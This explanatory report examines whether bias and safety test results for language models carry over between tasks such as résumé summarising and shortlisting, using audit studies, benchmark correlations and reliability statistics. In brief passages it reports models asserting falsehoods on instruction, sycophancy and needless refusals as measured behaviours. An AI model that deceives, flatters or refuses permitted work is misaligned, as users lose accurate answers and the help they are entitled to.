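# Whether a Language Model's Safety Test Results Carry Over to a Different Type of Task

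## What a safety test measures and what changes when the task changes

Companies that build large language models test them for bias and harmful behaviour, as do academic and government researchers. Each test uses one type of task, such as answering questions or summarising documents. Customers then use the same model for other types of task, and may have little besides the published result to judge it by. Researchers have begun to study how well results on one type of task predict results on another. Much of the evidence concerns hiring, and the method comes from older experiments on human employers.

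Suppose an employer reads that a model showed almost no bias when it summarised résumés, because the summaries were much the same whether the applicant's name was typically White or typically Black. The employer then has the model decide which applicants to interview. Real firms do something close to this. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) describes a two-stage hiring pipeline based on interviews with several corporations. Software ranks résumés by their similarity to the job advertisement, and a language model summarises those the software retrieves. The paper measures fairness differently at each stage. For the ranking, it measures how a résumé's position changes when the applicant's apparent group changes, and for the summaries, it checks for systematic differences in the text.

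### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation gives a model a task and a set of test cases, then scores its output with a metric. The task type is the kind of work: summarising, rating, deciding yes or no, ranking, translating, answering questions, or acting with software tools. In the employer's case, the model stays the same, but the task, test cases and metric all change.

| Part | The test the employer read about | The employer's own use |
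|---|---|---|
| Model | The same model | The same model |
| Task | Summarise one résumé | Choose who gets an interview |
| Test cases | Pairs of résumés that differ only in the name | Real applicants, who differ in everything |
| Metric | Differences between the summaries | Difference between groups in the share of applicants advanced |

Changing the task changes several things at once. Moving from summarizing a résumé to deciding whether to shortlist the candidate changes the question from what the résumé contains to whether it is good enough. It also changes the wording of the prompt and shortens the answer from a paragraph to a single word. In other cases the domain changes as well, for example from hiring to lending, or the model takes actions instead of giving answers, such as sending the rejection emails itself. Any of these changes could explain why a result fails to carry over, and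 an experiment that makes them all together cannot identify which one is responsible.

The form of the answer alone can affect what a test finds. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, covers several formats, including shortlist or reject, a suitability category from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four candidates. It reports that a model could change a résumé's score without changing its shortlist recommendation, so an auditor who compared scores would find a difference that an auditor who compared shortlists would miss. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) also tested two formats. It had a model score freelancers one at a time, then repeated the analysis with a prompt that asked the model to rank three of them, because real recruiters often compare candidates with each other.

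### Bias tests and alignment tests

Bias tests compare how a model treats different groups of people. Some measure allocational bias, an unequal distribution of jobs, money or other opportunities between groups. Others measure demeaning or stereotyped description, such as text that links women with nursing. An employer drawing up a shortlist needs to know about allocational bias. A test of summaries mostly measures description, although a summary that leaves out a candidate's best job could keep that candidate from getting an interview.

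Alignment tests check how a model behaves. The tester may ask the model for help with dangerous tasks and count how often it refuses, pressure it to say something false, or give it tools and see whether it stays within its permissions.

Most of the older public bias datasets deal with description. The benchmark *CEB* (2024) sorted many of them by type of bias, social group and task. It used two types of bias (stereotyping and toxicity, meaning insulting or hateful language), four social groups and five tasks. Existing datasets fitted only 13 of the 40 possible combinations, and none fitted classification, the task closest to a decision about a person.

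*CEB* added new test cases for most of the gaps, and its scores shifted with the task. Human graders rated toxicity about race in the output of GPT-4 and of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with higher scores being worse. GPT-4 scored 9.4 and Llama 9.0 when continuing a text, but in conversation GPT-4 scored 2.3 and Llama 21.7. Testing only text continuation would have missed this difference. The scores also depended on the grader, as Llama's conversation score was 12.0 when GPT-4 did the grading instead of humans. Both models are long out of date, so the numbers are useful only as an illustration.

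### The name-swap audit

The name-swap audit is the standard test for allocational bias in hiring. The tester submits identical applications that differ only in a name that signals race or gender, and compares the decisions. Labour economists turned to it because they could not determine from survey data whether employers discriminate. Two workers who look alike in a survey may look quite different to an employer who has the whole application. Researchers had earlier sent pairs of trained actors, one White and one from a minority, to apply for the same jobs. But the two actors always differed in something besides race. They also knew the study's purpose, and the visits cost so much that samples stayed small.

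Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), used résumés instead of actors. They took real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and sorted the résumés into stronger and weaker ones. To disguise the owners, they used Boston résumés in Chicago and Chicago résumés in Boston, changing the schools and employers. They chose new names from Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979, picking those whose frequency differed most between Black and White babies. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names like Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which many respondents did not associate with Black people.

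For most job advertisements, the economists sent two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. They randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name, then waited for employers to call.

The researchers sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements. Résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. The callback gap, the difference between two groups in the share of applicants advanced, was therefore 3.2 percentage points. The callback rate was 50% higher for White-sounding names. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap.

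Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that a name is only a signal of race and that some employers may not have noticed it. They measured callbacks, and said they could not translate the gap in callbacks into a gap in hiring or pay. The same transfer problem arises when a language model's safety test results are applied to a different type of task.

Kline, Rose and Walters ran the design on a far larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, with up to 125 jobs per company and up to eight applications per job. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

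Companies differed widely around the average. The most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A model with an average bias score of zero could likewise have opposite gaps on different kinds of test case.

The audit needs few changes to work on a language model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models a job posting and one candidate's profile at a time, and told them to act as a hiring manager and reply "yes" or "no". They tested each model on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, gave the two profiles different decisions in 1,396 pairs. The share of pairs that receive different decisions is called the flip rate, and here it was 5.8%. The White-named candidate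 got the "yes" in 953 of those pairs and the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, divided by 24,024, gives a callback gap of 2.12 percentage points.

Gao and colleagues say this gap is larger than the one among human employers, which they estimate at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. Kline and colleagues' headline figure for employers is 2.1 points, the same as the model's. The newer models showed no gap or a gap in favour of Black-sounding names, and audits of language models have produced conflicting results more generally. An audit like this one would give the employer in the example much better evidence than a test of summaries. However, it would still concern a tool that judges one applicant at a time, and the employer might prefer one that compares four.

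### Why people infer from one task to another

An employer could run a name-swap audit on its own shortlisting prompt, and New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires a bias audit. But a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. It can summarise, rank, translate and book meetings, for any trade and in many languages, and each combination would need its own test cases and metric. Gao and colleagues needed 48,048 answers from each model to test for racial bias under a single prompt. Collecting the answers may take little work, but writing realistic test cases and finding a metric that people will accept takes more, and someone has to do both again whenever the task changes.

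Developers publish scores on a short list of benchmarks in a system card, the document that describes a new model and its tests. Anthropic's September 2026 card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. About seven of its more than 200 pages concern bias and political integrity, and those pages report three sets of tests. One compares the model's responses to 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political sides, and another uses harmful and harmless requests about elections.

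The remaining test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), is the only one that deals with demographic groups. In a typical item, two people aged 78 and 22 are organising a book club, and the question is which of them was forgetful. The right answer is "unknown" unless an extra sentence shows who it was. Mythos 5.1 correctly answered 100% of the questions without the extra sentence and 89.9% of those with it. Its bias scores were 0.03% and −0.91% respectively, where zero means that errors lean neither towards stereotypes nor away from them.

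These are good results, but none of the three test sets requires the model to rate, shortlist or rank job applicants. Anthropic's June 2026 system card lists the same three sets. An employer looking there for evidence about shortlisting would instead find a strong score on reading comprehension about stereotypes.

The alignment tests in the September card cover more kinds of work, and the scores vary widely. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.3% of single messages that touched on suicide or self-harm. In longer conversations on the subject, its responses were appropriate 60% of the time (±14 points). Both figures are for the model without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its own chat app. Adding those instructions raised the conversation score to 94%. The test cases and the metric also changed between the two tests, so the length of the exchange may not account for the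 whole drop. Still, a developer who had read only the single-message score would have been badly prepared for the longer conversations.

### A stable disposition or a product of the task

Applying a test result to a different task assumes something about what the test measured. One possible assumption is that training gave the model a stable disposition, such as associating names with merit or treating groups alike, that affects its output on any task. If so, a test on summaries measures the same disposition as a test on shortlists, and a good result on either is favorable evidence about both.

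Some evidence points this way. Gao and colleagues found that models which favoured White-sounding names also tended to favour men, and they interpreted the correlation as a sign of a common mechanism in alignment training. Human employers also appear consistent. In Kline and colleagues' data, a company's racial gap persisted over time and across states. But neither finding involves a change of task. The models answered the same yes-or-no question throughout, and the companies were always deciding whether to contact an applicant for an entry-level job. Kline and colleagues cite some studies that come closer to testing a change of task, in which discrimination at the callback stage predicted later hiring decisions. They also warn that an audit of callbacks can miss bias that appears only at later stages.

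The opposite idea is that each task produces the behaviour separately, and the model has no general opinion of applicants for a test to uncover. A request for a summary draws on what the model learned from summaries, where the applicant's name may hardly matter, while a request for a choice draws on what it learned from people choosing. Alignment training may also have covered one kind of request and missed the other. Findings on honesty in Mythos 5.1 fit this idea fairly well. Anthropic reports that the model followed instructions to assert falsehoods more often than recent Claude models did, at least where the harm seemed low, but was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

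If dispositions are stable, the ranking of models from most to least biased should stay the same across tasks, and a correction made on one task should work on another. If the task produces the behaviour, we have no reason to expect either result.

Even when a result fails to carry over, the model's disposition may be unchanged, because a different form of answer can hide it. For example, a model might add one point out of 100 to every application with a White-sounding name. If it shortlists everyone who scores 60 or more, the extra point changes the outcome only for applicants who would otherwise have fallen just short, and an audit of a few hundred résumés could easily find no gap. If it ranks four applicants with identical qualifications, the same point puts the White-sounding names on top every time. If it writes summaries, there is no score, so the bias would show up in the choice of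 words, if at all.

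## How to measure whether a result carries over

Suppose the model that adds a point for every White-sounding name has a callback gap of 0.2 percentage points when it shortlists applicants and 30 percentage points when it ranks them. The same group gains both times, but the second gap is 150 times the first. The shortlisting result carried over if the employer wanted to know which group the model favors, but not if the employer wanted to know the size of the gap.

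### Size, direction and order

A claim that a result transfers can mean that the size of the bias is similar on both tasks, that the same group gains on both, or that the order of models from least to most biased is the same. Any one of these can hold while the other two fail. The invented table below gives the callback gaps of three models, in percentage points, on a first task, where all the gaps are small, and on three other tasks. A positive gap means the model favours applicants with White-sounding names, and a negative gap means it favours those with Black-sounding names.

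| Model | First task | Only the size carries over | Only the direction carries over | Only the order carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | −2.4 | +12 | −5 |
| B | +2.2 | −2.2 | +9 | −10 |
| C | +2.4 | −2.0 | +6 | −15 |

If only the size carries over, every gap is still about two points, but the gaps now favour the other group instead of White-sounding names, and A is the most biased model instead of the least. If only the direction carries over, the gaps still favour White-sounding names, but they are much larger than before, and A is the most biased here too. If only the order carries over, A is still the least biased and C the most, but the gaps are several times larger and favour the other group.

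An employer choosing between models mainly needs to know whether their ranking carries over to the new task. An employer that has already bought a model needs to know whether the size of the gap between its scores for White-sounding and Black-sounding names carries over, so that it can decide whether the gap is tolerable. Anyone planning a correction needs to know whether the gap's direction carries over, because adding points for Black-sounding names helps only if the gap still favours White-sounding ones.

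Size is the hardest of the three to compare, because the two tests have to use the same units. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a paper on bias scores in different languages, borrows the rule from psychological testing that scores from two versions of a test are comparable only if both versions measure the same thing. A callback gap and a difference in the wording of summaries measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared.

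Researchers can compare how two very different tests rank the same models, even if the tests use different units. They usually measure the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

### Model effects and interactions

A simple statistical model helps to explain when order carries over. It splits the bias of model m on task t into five parts:

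bias(m, t) = mean + model effect(m) + task effect(t) + interaction(m, t) + noise

Suppose the average gap over all models and tasks is 2 points. Model B's gaps are 1 point higher than average (the model effect), and ranking adds 3 points to every model's gap (the task effect). B's gap on ranking is also 2 points smaller than these two effects alone would give (the interaction). Its true gap on ranking is then 2 + 1 + 3 − 2 = 4 points, and the measured gap will be a little above or below that because of noise.

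The task effect shifts every model's gap by the same amount, so the models stay in the same order. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners, likewise distinguishes errors that reorder the things being scored from errors that shift every score up or down. Bias is harder to interpret because the best score is zero. If a task effect of −3 points moves one model from +3 to 0 and another from 0 to −3, their numerical order stays the same, but the first model is now the fair one and the second is biased.

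The interaction is what scrambles the order. Suppose the interactions on different tasks are unrelated to each other and there is no noise. Then the only thing a model's scores on two tasks have in common, apart from shifts that affect every model, is the model effect, and the expected correlation between the tasks is

correlation = variance of model effects / (variance of model effects + variance of interactions)

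If the variance of the model effects is three times that of the interactions, the correlation is 0.75. It is 0.5 if the variances are equal, and 0.25 if the interactions have three times the variance of the model effects. A stable disposition, in the sense discussed earlier, would appear as large model effects and small interactions. The formula treats every pair of tasks alike, which is surely too simple. Rating and ranking the same applicants probably have more in common than rating applicants and translating sentences.

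Running a longer test does not remove the interaction between model and task. A hundred thousand shortlisting decisions will measure a model's shortlisting bias very precisely, but the result will still include whatever is peculiar to shortlisting. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem mathematically for leaderboards of AI agents, using results from 22 benchmarks. Scores there depend on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its answers into actions. The paper estimates that even an infinite number of similar test items would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because too few scaffolds had been tried. Spreading the same number of items over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of a ranking across diverse tasks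 from 0.44 to 0.75. The data cover whether agents succeed at their work, not whether they are fair or safe, but the same arithmetic applies to fairness and safety tests.

There is less data on safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and needless refusals. It ran each benchmark directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1% of the variation in whether an answer was safe, the model for 1.5%, and the interaction between model and benchmark for 1.9%. Most of the rest was variation between individual answers under the same conditions.

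Putting 1.5 and 1.9 into the formula gives a correlation of about 0.44 between two benchmarks. This is only a rough guide because these percentages are not quite the variances the formula requires. Gringras instead averaged each model's results over all four benchmarks and all four scaffolds, and estimated how reliably that average would rank models if the benchmarks and scaffolds were different ones of the same kind. His estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the average could be useless for ranking models or very good at it.

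The estimate is this imprecise, despite sixty thousand answers, because it rests on five models, after Gringras left out one with missing data. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies the same statistics to benchmarks graded by language models, points out that how much we know about differences between systems depends on the number of systems. This is a problem for most research on transfer, because answers are easy to collect but there are only so many models worth testing, and many of them come from the same few companies.

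### Noisy tests

If a tester reran an audit with a fresh set of résumés, the scores would change. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation between models' scores that reflects real differences rather than this noise. Testers often estimate it by splitting the test cases into two halves and checking whether both halves rank the models in the same order.

Noise in either test weakens the correlation between them:

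observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

Since the true correlation cannot be more than 1, the square root is a cap. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.5 can be expected to show a correlation of at most 0.5, even if the models' real biases follow exactly the same order on both tasks. (With only a few models, luck can push a particular result above the cap.)

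Psychologists have used this formula since Charles Spearman published it in 1904. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old manual for aptitude test designers, uses it to check test scores against foremen's ratings of their workers. The ratings were usually unreliable, so the manual advises comparing the correlation with the cap rather than with 1.

Many bias tests for language models do not rank models reliably. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) reports split-half reliabilities for ten bias tests on ten frontier models. The two highest were 0.57 for WinoBias, which tests how models interpret pronouns in sentences about occupations, and 0.56 for a hiring test, so the correlation between those two tests could be expected to reach 0.57 at most. OpinionQA, a test based on opinion surveys, had a reliability of 0.04, which limits its expected correlation with the hiring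 test to 0.15. For BBQ, the question-answering test in Anthropic's system cards, the two halves ranked the models in conflicting orders, so the test gave no usable signal about which model was more biased.

A test this noisy can still detect bias, because its average score over all ten models may clearly differ from zero. Ranking the models is harder because the differences between them are often small. Reliability therefore depends on which models are in the sample as well as on the test. If every model is close to a perfect score, they will be hard to rank even with a careful test.

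Researchers can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the cap. Schumacker explains in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that this helps distinguish a correlation that is low because of measurement error from one that is low because the two things are unrelated. If WinoBias and the hiring test correlated at 0.28, the corrected figure would be 0.5. But he warns that the correction is no substitute for precise measurement. An observed correlation of 0.2 between OpinionQA and the hiring test would give a corrected figure of 1.3, which is impossible. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the correction on human questionnaire data, reduces such values to 1. I would take a corrected value above 1 as a sign that the test was too noisy to use.

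A low correlation between two unreliable tests is weak evidence against transfer, because noise pulls correlations towards zero. Noise is a less plausible explanation for a strongly negative correlation, because on average it does not reverse a correlation's sign.

### A worked example from HALF

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) examined whether bias transfers between applications. It tested eight models on twelve datasets from nine domains and combined the results by weighting each domain by the harm a biased output could do. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health got a weight of 3; education, recommendations and translation got a weight of 2; and news summaries and general chatbots got a weight of 1.

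The paper concludes that bias does not transfer predictably, mostly because some models have uneven scores. On a scale where 1 is fairest, Llama 3B scored 0.87 in education and 0.16 in movie recommendations, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 in recommendations and 0.10 on one of the mental health datasets. The paper's other finding, that weighting scores by harm substantially changes the ranking of models, looks like a mistake. The paper gives Claude 4 an unweighted total of 76.3, but the model's twelve dataset scores average about 61. Recalculating the totals from the dataset scores shows that the weights only swap two pairs of neighbouring models, so the individual dataset scores are more reliable than the paper's totals and rankings.

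The tests include a summarising task and a hiring task, which is close to the employer's problem in the previous section. In the summarising task, the models wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles from 683 pairs. The two articles in each pair differed only in whether the people in them were men or women. In the hiring task, the models were given a job description and a résumé and answered "Admit" or "Reject". The researchers made six versions of each résumé by adding a phrase such as "Arab female software engineer", and counted how often the decision differed from the decision for a neutral version.

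| Model | Summarising score | Rank | Recruitment score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.75 | 1 | 0.22 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.64 | 2 | 0.51 | 5 |
| Llama 1B | 0.57 | 3 | 0.13 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.54 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Llama 8B | 0.49 | 5 | 0.47 | 6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.43 | 6 | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | 0.37 | 7 | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 8 | 0.68 | 3 |

The Spearman correlation between the two columns is about −0.75. (This and the other correlations below are this report's calculations from the published scores.) Models that summarised more fairly tended to make less fair hiring decisions. An employer who chose Llama 3B for its summarising score would have got a model that changed its hiring decisions 30.5% of the time when the applicant's stated identity changed. Claude 4, which ranked sixth at summarising, changed its decisions 9.1% of the time.

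With only eight models, this correlation is uncertain, and its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.95 to about −0.1. If the two orders were unrelated, a correlation this far from zero would occur about one time in twenty. Twelve datasets make 66 pairs, so roughly three pairs should have a correlation this far from zero by chance alone.

The correlations for the other pairs vary widely. Recruitment scores correlate at about 0.90 with scores on both medical questions and translation, at 0.83 with BBQ scores, and at −0.92 with scores on legal judgments. The average over all 66 pairs is 0.03. This average is more informative than any single pair, because someone could find a pair in the table to support any theory about transfer. It also fits the paper's conclusion that a model's rank on one task is generally a poor guide to its rank on another.

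Much of the pattern comes from the three small Llama models, which do badly at recruitment and fairly well at summarising. Without them the correlation is still about −0.67, but that is based on only five models. BBQ's correlation with recruitment weakens more, from 0.83 to 0.24, so BBQ mostly measured the difference between small models and large ones. It would have been little help to an employer choosing between two large models.

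Differences in metric, domain and demographic group could each have produced some of the disagreement between the hiring and summarising scores. The hiring score comes from the flip rate, which measures how often decisions changed but not who gained. The summarising score averages three measures: differences in gendered words, how often the summary names the right person, and the invention of people who are not in the article. Individually, these correlate with stability in hiring at about −0.2, −0.6 and −0.4, so the strength of the negative correlation depends heavily on which one we pick. The summarising task also used news articles and varied only gender, while the hiring task used résumés and varied ethnicity as well.

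Some of the scores may not reflect bias. In the legal task, the Llama models were so inaccurate that their accuracy could not differ much between groups, which made them look fair. On the other mental health dataset, Llama 3B and Llama 8B refused thousands of prompts, and the scoring counted the empty answers as bias.

Finally, HALF can only show how models rank against each other. Mekky and colleagues rescaled each dataset's results against the average of the eight models, which removes the task effect. A score of 0.71 means that a model did better than most of the others, but all of them may have been badly biased. HALF also has only one score for each model on each dataset, and as *Ask Which, Not How Good* notes, a design without repeated runs cannot separate the interaction from noise. Claude 4 and o4-mini differed by 0.3 points in flip rate, or about nine decisions out of 3,000, so a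 second run could easily have reversed their order.

### When neither test finds bias

Auditors often report "no significant bias". Getting this result on both summaries and shortlists doesn't show that a good result has carried over, because it means only that the gap in each test was too small to distinguish from chance. That can happen even when the bias is large, if the test is small enough.

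To interpret a result like this, we need to know the test's detection floor, which is the smallest effect it could reliably have found. "Reliably" conventionally means four times out of five, which puts the floor at about 2.8 times the standard error (the typical size of the random error in the estimate). *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the detection floor for each effect it looked for and did not find.

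An audit with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points has a detection floor of 4.2 points. About 260 pairs of applications would give that standard error if the model flipped as often as GPT-3.5-turbo did in Gao and colleagues' audit. A model with a true gap of 2.1 points, the same gap Kline and colleagues found among large American employers, would then pass as "no significant bias" about 70% of the time. With Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs, the floor is roughly 0.4 points, if we treat the pairs as independent.

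A test that can detect only effects of several percentage points or more can miss biases of the size researchers find. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of biases that models fail to mention, found effects between 1.5 and 6.0 percentage points, with a median of 3.1. The smallest effects tended to come from experiments with larger samples or looser statistical thresholds.

Consider a model that has no gap on one task and a gap of 2.1 points on a second. Its result does not carry over, but the 260-pair audit, run once on each task, would detect no gap on either about two times in three.

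Anyone who claims that a task changed a model's bias should test the difference between the gaps on the two tasks directly. Suppose an audit finds a gap of 3.2 points on one task, which is significant, and 2.6 on another, which is not. The gaps differ by only 0.6 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.1, so these results don't show that the bias disappeared on the second task.

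An auditor can check how small a bias an analysis can detect by planting biases of known size in the data and seeing whether the analysis recovers them. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) did this with rankings of medical patients in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. The analysis estimated a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but its estimates for differences of 0.05 and 0.10 were too uncertain to rule out zero.

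To show that a bias is absent or negligible, an auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap too small to matter, such as 2 points in either direction. The auditor then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a true gap of +2 or more and one to reject a true gap of −2 or less. If both succeed, the auditor can conclude that the gap is inside the margin. In practice, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval fits between −2 and +2. The 260-pair audit could not pass this test, because even if it found a gap of exactly zero, its interval would run from about −2.5 to +2.5.

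A difference in safety scores can be statistically significant and still small enough for the scores to count as equivalent. One of the scaffolds that Gringras tested lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points. This was statistically significant because there were so many answers, but it was well within his equivalence margin of 2 points. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) similarly notes that, with its more than eleven thousand paired trials, an effect far too small to matter would still be significant.

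Auditors have to choose the margin before they see the data. If they choose it afterward, making it just wide enough to pass, they show only that gaps larger than the margin are unlikely, as *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* says of its own results. This is useful, but whether the remaining gap is negligible is a separate judgment. Passing on one task also doesn't establish that the result would pass on another. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty of a size reported elsewhere, but their tests in lending and medical triage were not precise enough to do so.

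If a model passes an equivalence test with the same margin on two tasks, that is evidence that the size of a good result carried over. The test doesn't show whether models rank in the same order on both tasks. When ten models are all within half a point of zero on both tasks, their ranking is mostly noise, so a correlation near zero between the tasks would be no cause for concern.

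## Whether bias benchmarks predict bias in applications

Researchers began comparing bias tests with applications several years ago, using language software much simpler than today's models. The first large comparison found that a common test predicted almost nothing about bias in applications. Later studies showed that this was partly due to how the comparison was done, because the test and the application often involved different stereotypes. Studies of newer models have found some very high correlations and some near zero, and how closely the two measurements match explains much of the difference.

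### Word embeddings

Much of the language software of the 2010s relied on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar numbers, so "nurse" can end up closer to "she" than to "he". Researchers measured this with the Word Embedding Association Test, modelled on a psychological test of how readily people pair words from different categories. The tester picks two sets of target words, such as career and family words, and two sets of attribute words, such as male and female words. For each target word w, the tester calculates

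association(w) = average similarity of w to the male words − average similarity of w to the female words

and then compares the two target sets:

score = (average association of career words − average association of family words) / standard deviation of the associations

If career words average +0.06, family words average −0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.08, the score is (0.06 − (−0.04)) / 0.08 = 1.25. A score of zero means career words lean no more towards men than family words do.

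The test takes little work because it needs no application. Researchers used it to show that their methods for removing bias from embeddings worked, assuming that fairer embeddings would make fairer software. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, checked that assumption on two applications. The first worked out which person a pronoun refers to, and was tested on the WinoBias sentences about occupations. A biased system makes more mistakes when the physician is "she" than when the physician is "he". The second detected hate speech on Twitter, and its bias was the difference in accuracy between tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women. A Spanish version also covered tweets aimed at migrants.

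To get embeddings with many levels of bias, the researchers either removed sentences from the training text or moved words closer together or further apart after the embeddings were trained. After each change, they retrained the application and measured bias in both the embeddings and the application again, which gave them hundreds of trained models.

No correlation was consistent across tasks, languages and types of embedding. The best results were for pronouns, where word2vec embeddings showed a moderate positive correlation but fastText embeddings showed none. In English hate speech detection, the correlation for the share of hateful tweets caught was moderately positive under one method of changing the bias and moderately negative under the other. Reducing the association score could therefore have made the hate speech detector less fair.

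### Matching the test to the application

These results could mean that associations between words have little effect on what an application does, or that the test measured the wrong associations. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, found evidence for the second explanation. They used language models trained to guess people's occupations from short biographies, and compared bias in the guesses with how easily gender could be recovered from the models' internal representations. When both measurements used the biographies, r² was 0.567, or a correlation of about 0.75. When they kept the same models and application but took the internal measurement on WinoBias sentences, r² fell to 0.025, or a correlation of about 0.16.

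The mix of test cases can change a bias result even when they all come from one dataset. Orgad and Belinkov calculated the gender gap in precision (how often the model is right when it names a given occupation) and correlated it with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set, but −0.80 or −0.89, depending on the method, after they balanced the test set so that every occupation had equal numbers of men and women. Over 90% of the nurses in the original data were women, so a guess of "nurse" was more likely to be right for a woman whether or not the model relied on a stereotype. Balancing removed that advantage and exposed the wrong guesses.

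Katô and Miyao (2024) revisited the 2020 experiment in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. They pointed out that one of its association tests measured whether maths words were closer to men and arts words closer to women, while WinoBias covers stereotypes such as male doctors and female secretaries. They therefore took the test's word lists from the application's own data and repeated the comparison with 45 versions of each embedding.

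| Application | Correlation with standard word lists | Correlation with matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving pronouns | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Detecting hate speech | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.23 to 0.33 |

For pronouns, changing the word lists turned the association score from a useless predictor of bias into a very good one. However, Katô and Miyao also used the matched words to make the embeddings more or less biased. This altered the same occupations that WinoBias tests, so a high correlation is less surprising than it would be among embeddings that differ for ordinary reasons. The score also predicted the order of the embeddings by bias much better than the size of the bias, since an embedding with a score of zero could still produce a gap of about 0.1 in the pronoun system's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

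Matching the words helped little with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the detector cannot rely only on the associations of single words. WinoBias is much closer to the association test, since the system has to link a pronoun to one of two occupations. If they are right, a test has to involve the same stereotype as the application and use the information in the same way.

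### Short tests and longer writing

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) made the comparison for models that write text. They held the stereotype constant by using the same 40 occupations in nearly every test, half of them mostly male and half mostly female. They called the usual short benchmarks "trick tests" because these use contrived sentences to provoke bias. They compared these benchmarks with three tasks that people might really give a model: writing bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job, describing imaginary product users, and writing short paragraphs for people learning English.

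The researchers scored the short tests and the longer texts with the same three metrics. One of them, neutrality, measures how far a model is from making men and women equally common in each job:

neutrality = average over occupations of |share male − share female|

If 24 of 30 stories about accountants have a male main character, accountants contribute |0.8 − 0.2| = 0.6 to the first metric, neutrality. The second metric, skew, leaves out the absolute value, so a surplus of male accountants can cancel a surplus of female nurses. The third metric measures agreement with stereotypes. The researchers ran the short version of neutrality and skew by giving the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and comparing the probabilities of male and female next words. They used WinoBias for the short version of the stereotype metric.

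Lum and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. Among the Llama models, the middle size was the least biased on all three short tests. Across the nine combinations of realistic task and metric, it was the least biased only twice, on neutrality in the English exercises and on skew in the bedtime stories. A random choice among the three sizes would be right three times out of nine on average. The Flan-PaLM results looked similar. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a developer who had carefully tested the models on bedtime stories would still not have known which one to use for language exercises.

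This result is more worrying than a disagreement caused by different word lists, because the occupations and formulas stayed the same. But the short tests were still rather different tasks from writing stories. Few sentences continue "accountant is" with "his" or "her", so that test compares the probabilities of words the model would rarely write there. WinoBias tests whether the model understands a sentence about a woman physician, while the stories test whether the model makes a physician a woman when it invents the character.

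The experiment was also small. Two successes out of nine could come from a useless test or a weakly useful one, especially as the nine comparisons reuse the same three models. Both model families are several generations old, and the study covered only gender and occupation. Lum and colleagues acknowledge that they did not base their prompts on a systematic review of how people phrase such requests. Their finding is a good reason to test the actual application, but it is too limited to show that no short test can predict bias in longer writing.

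### Newer tests on the same cases

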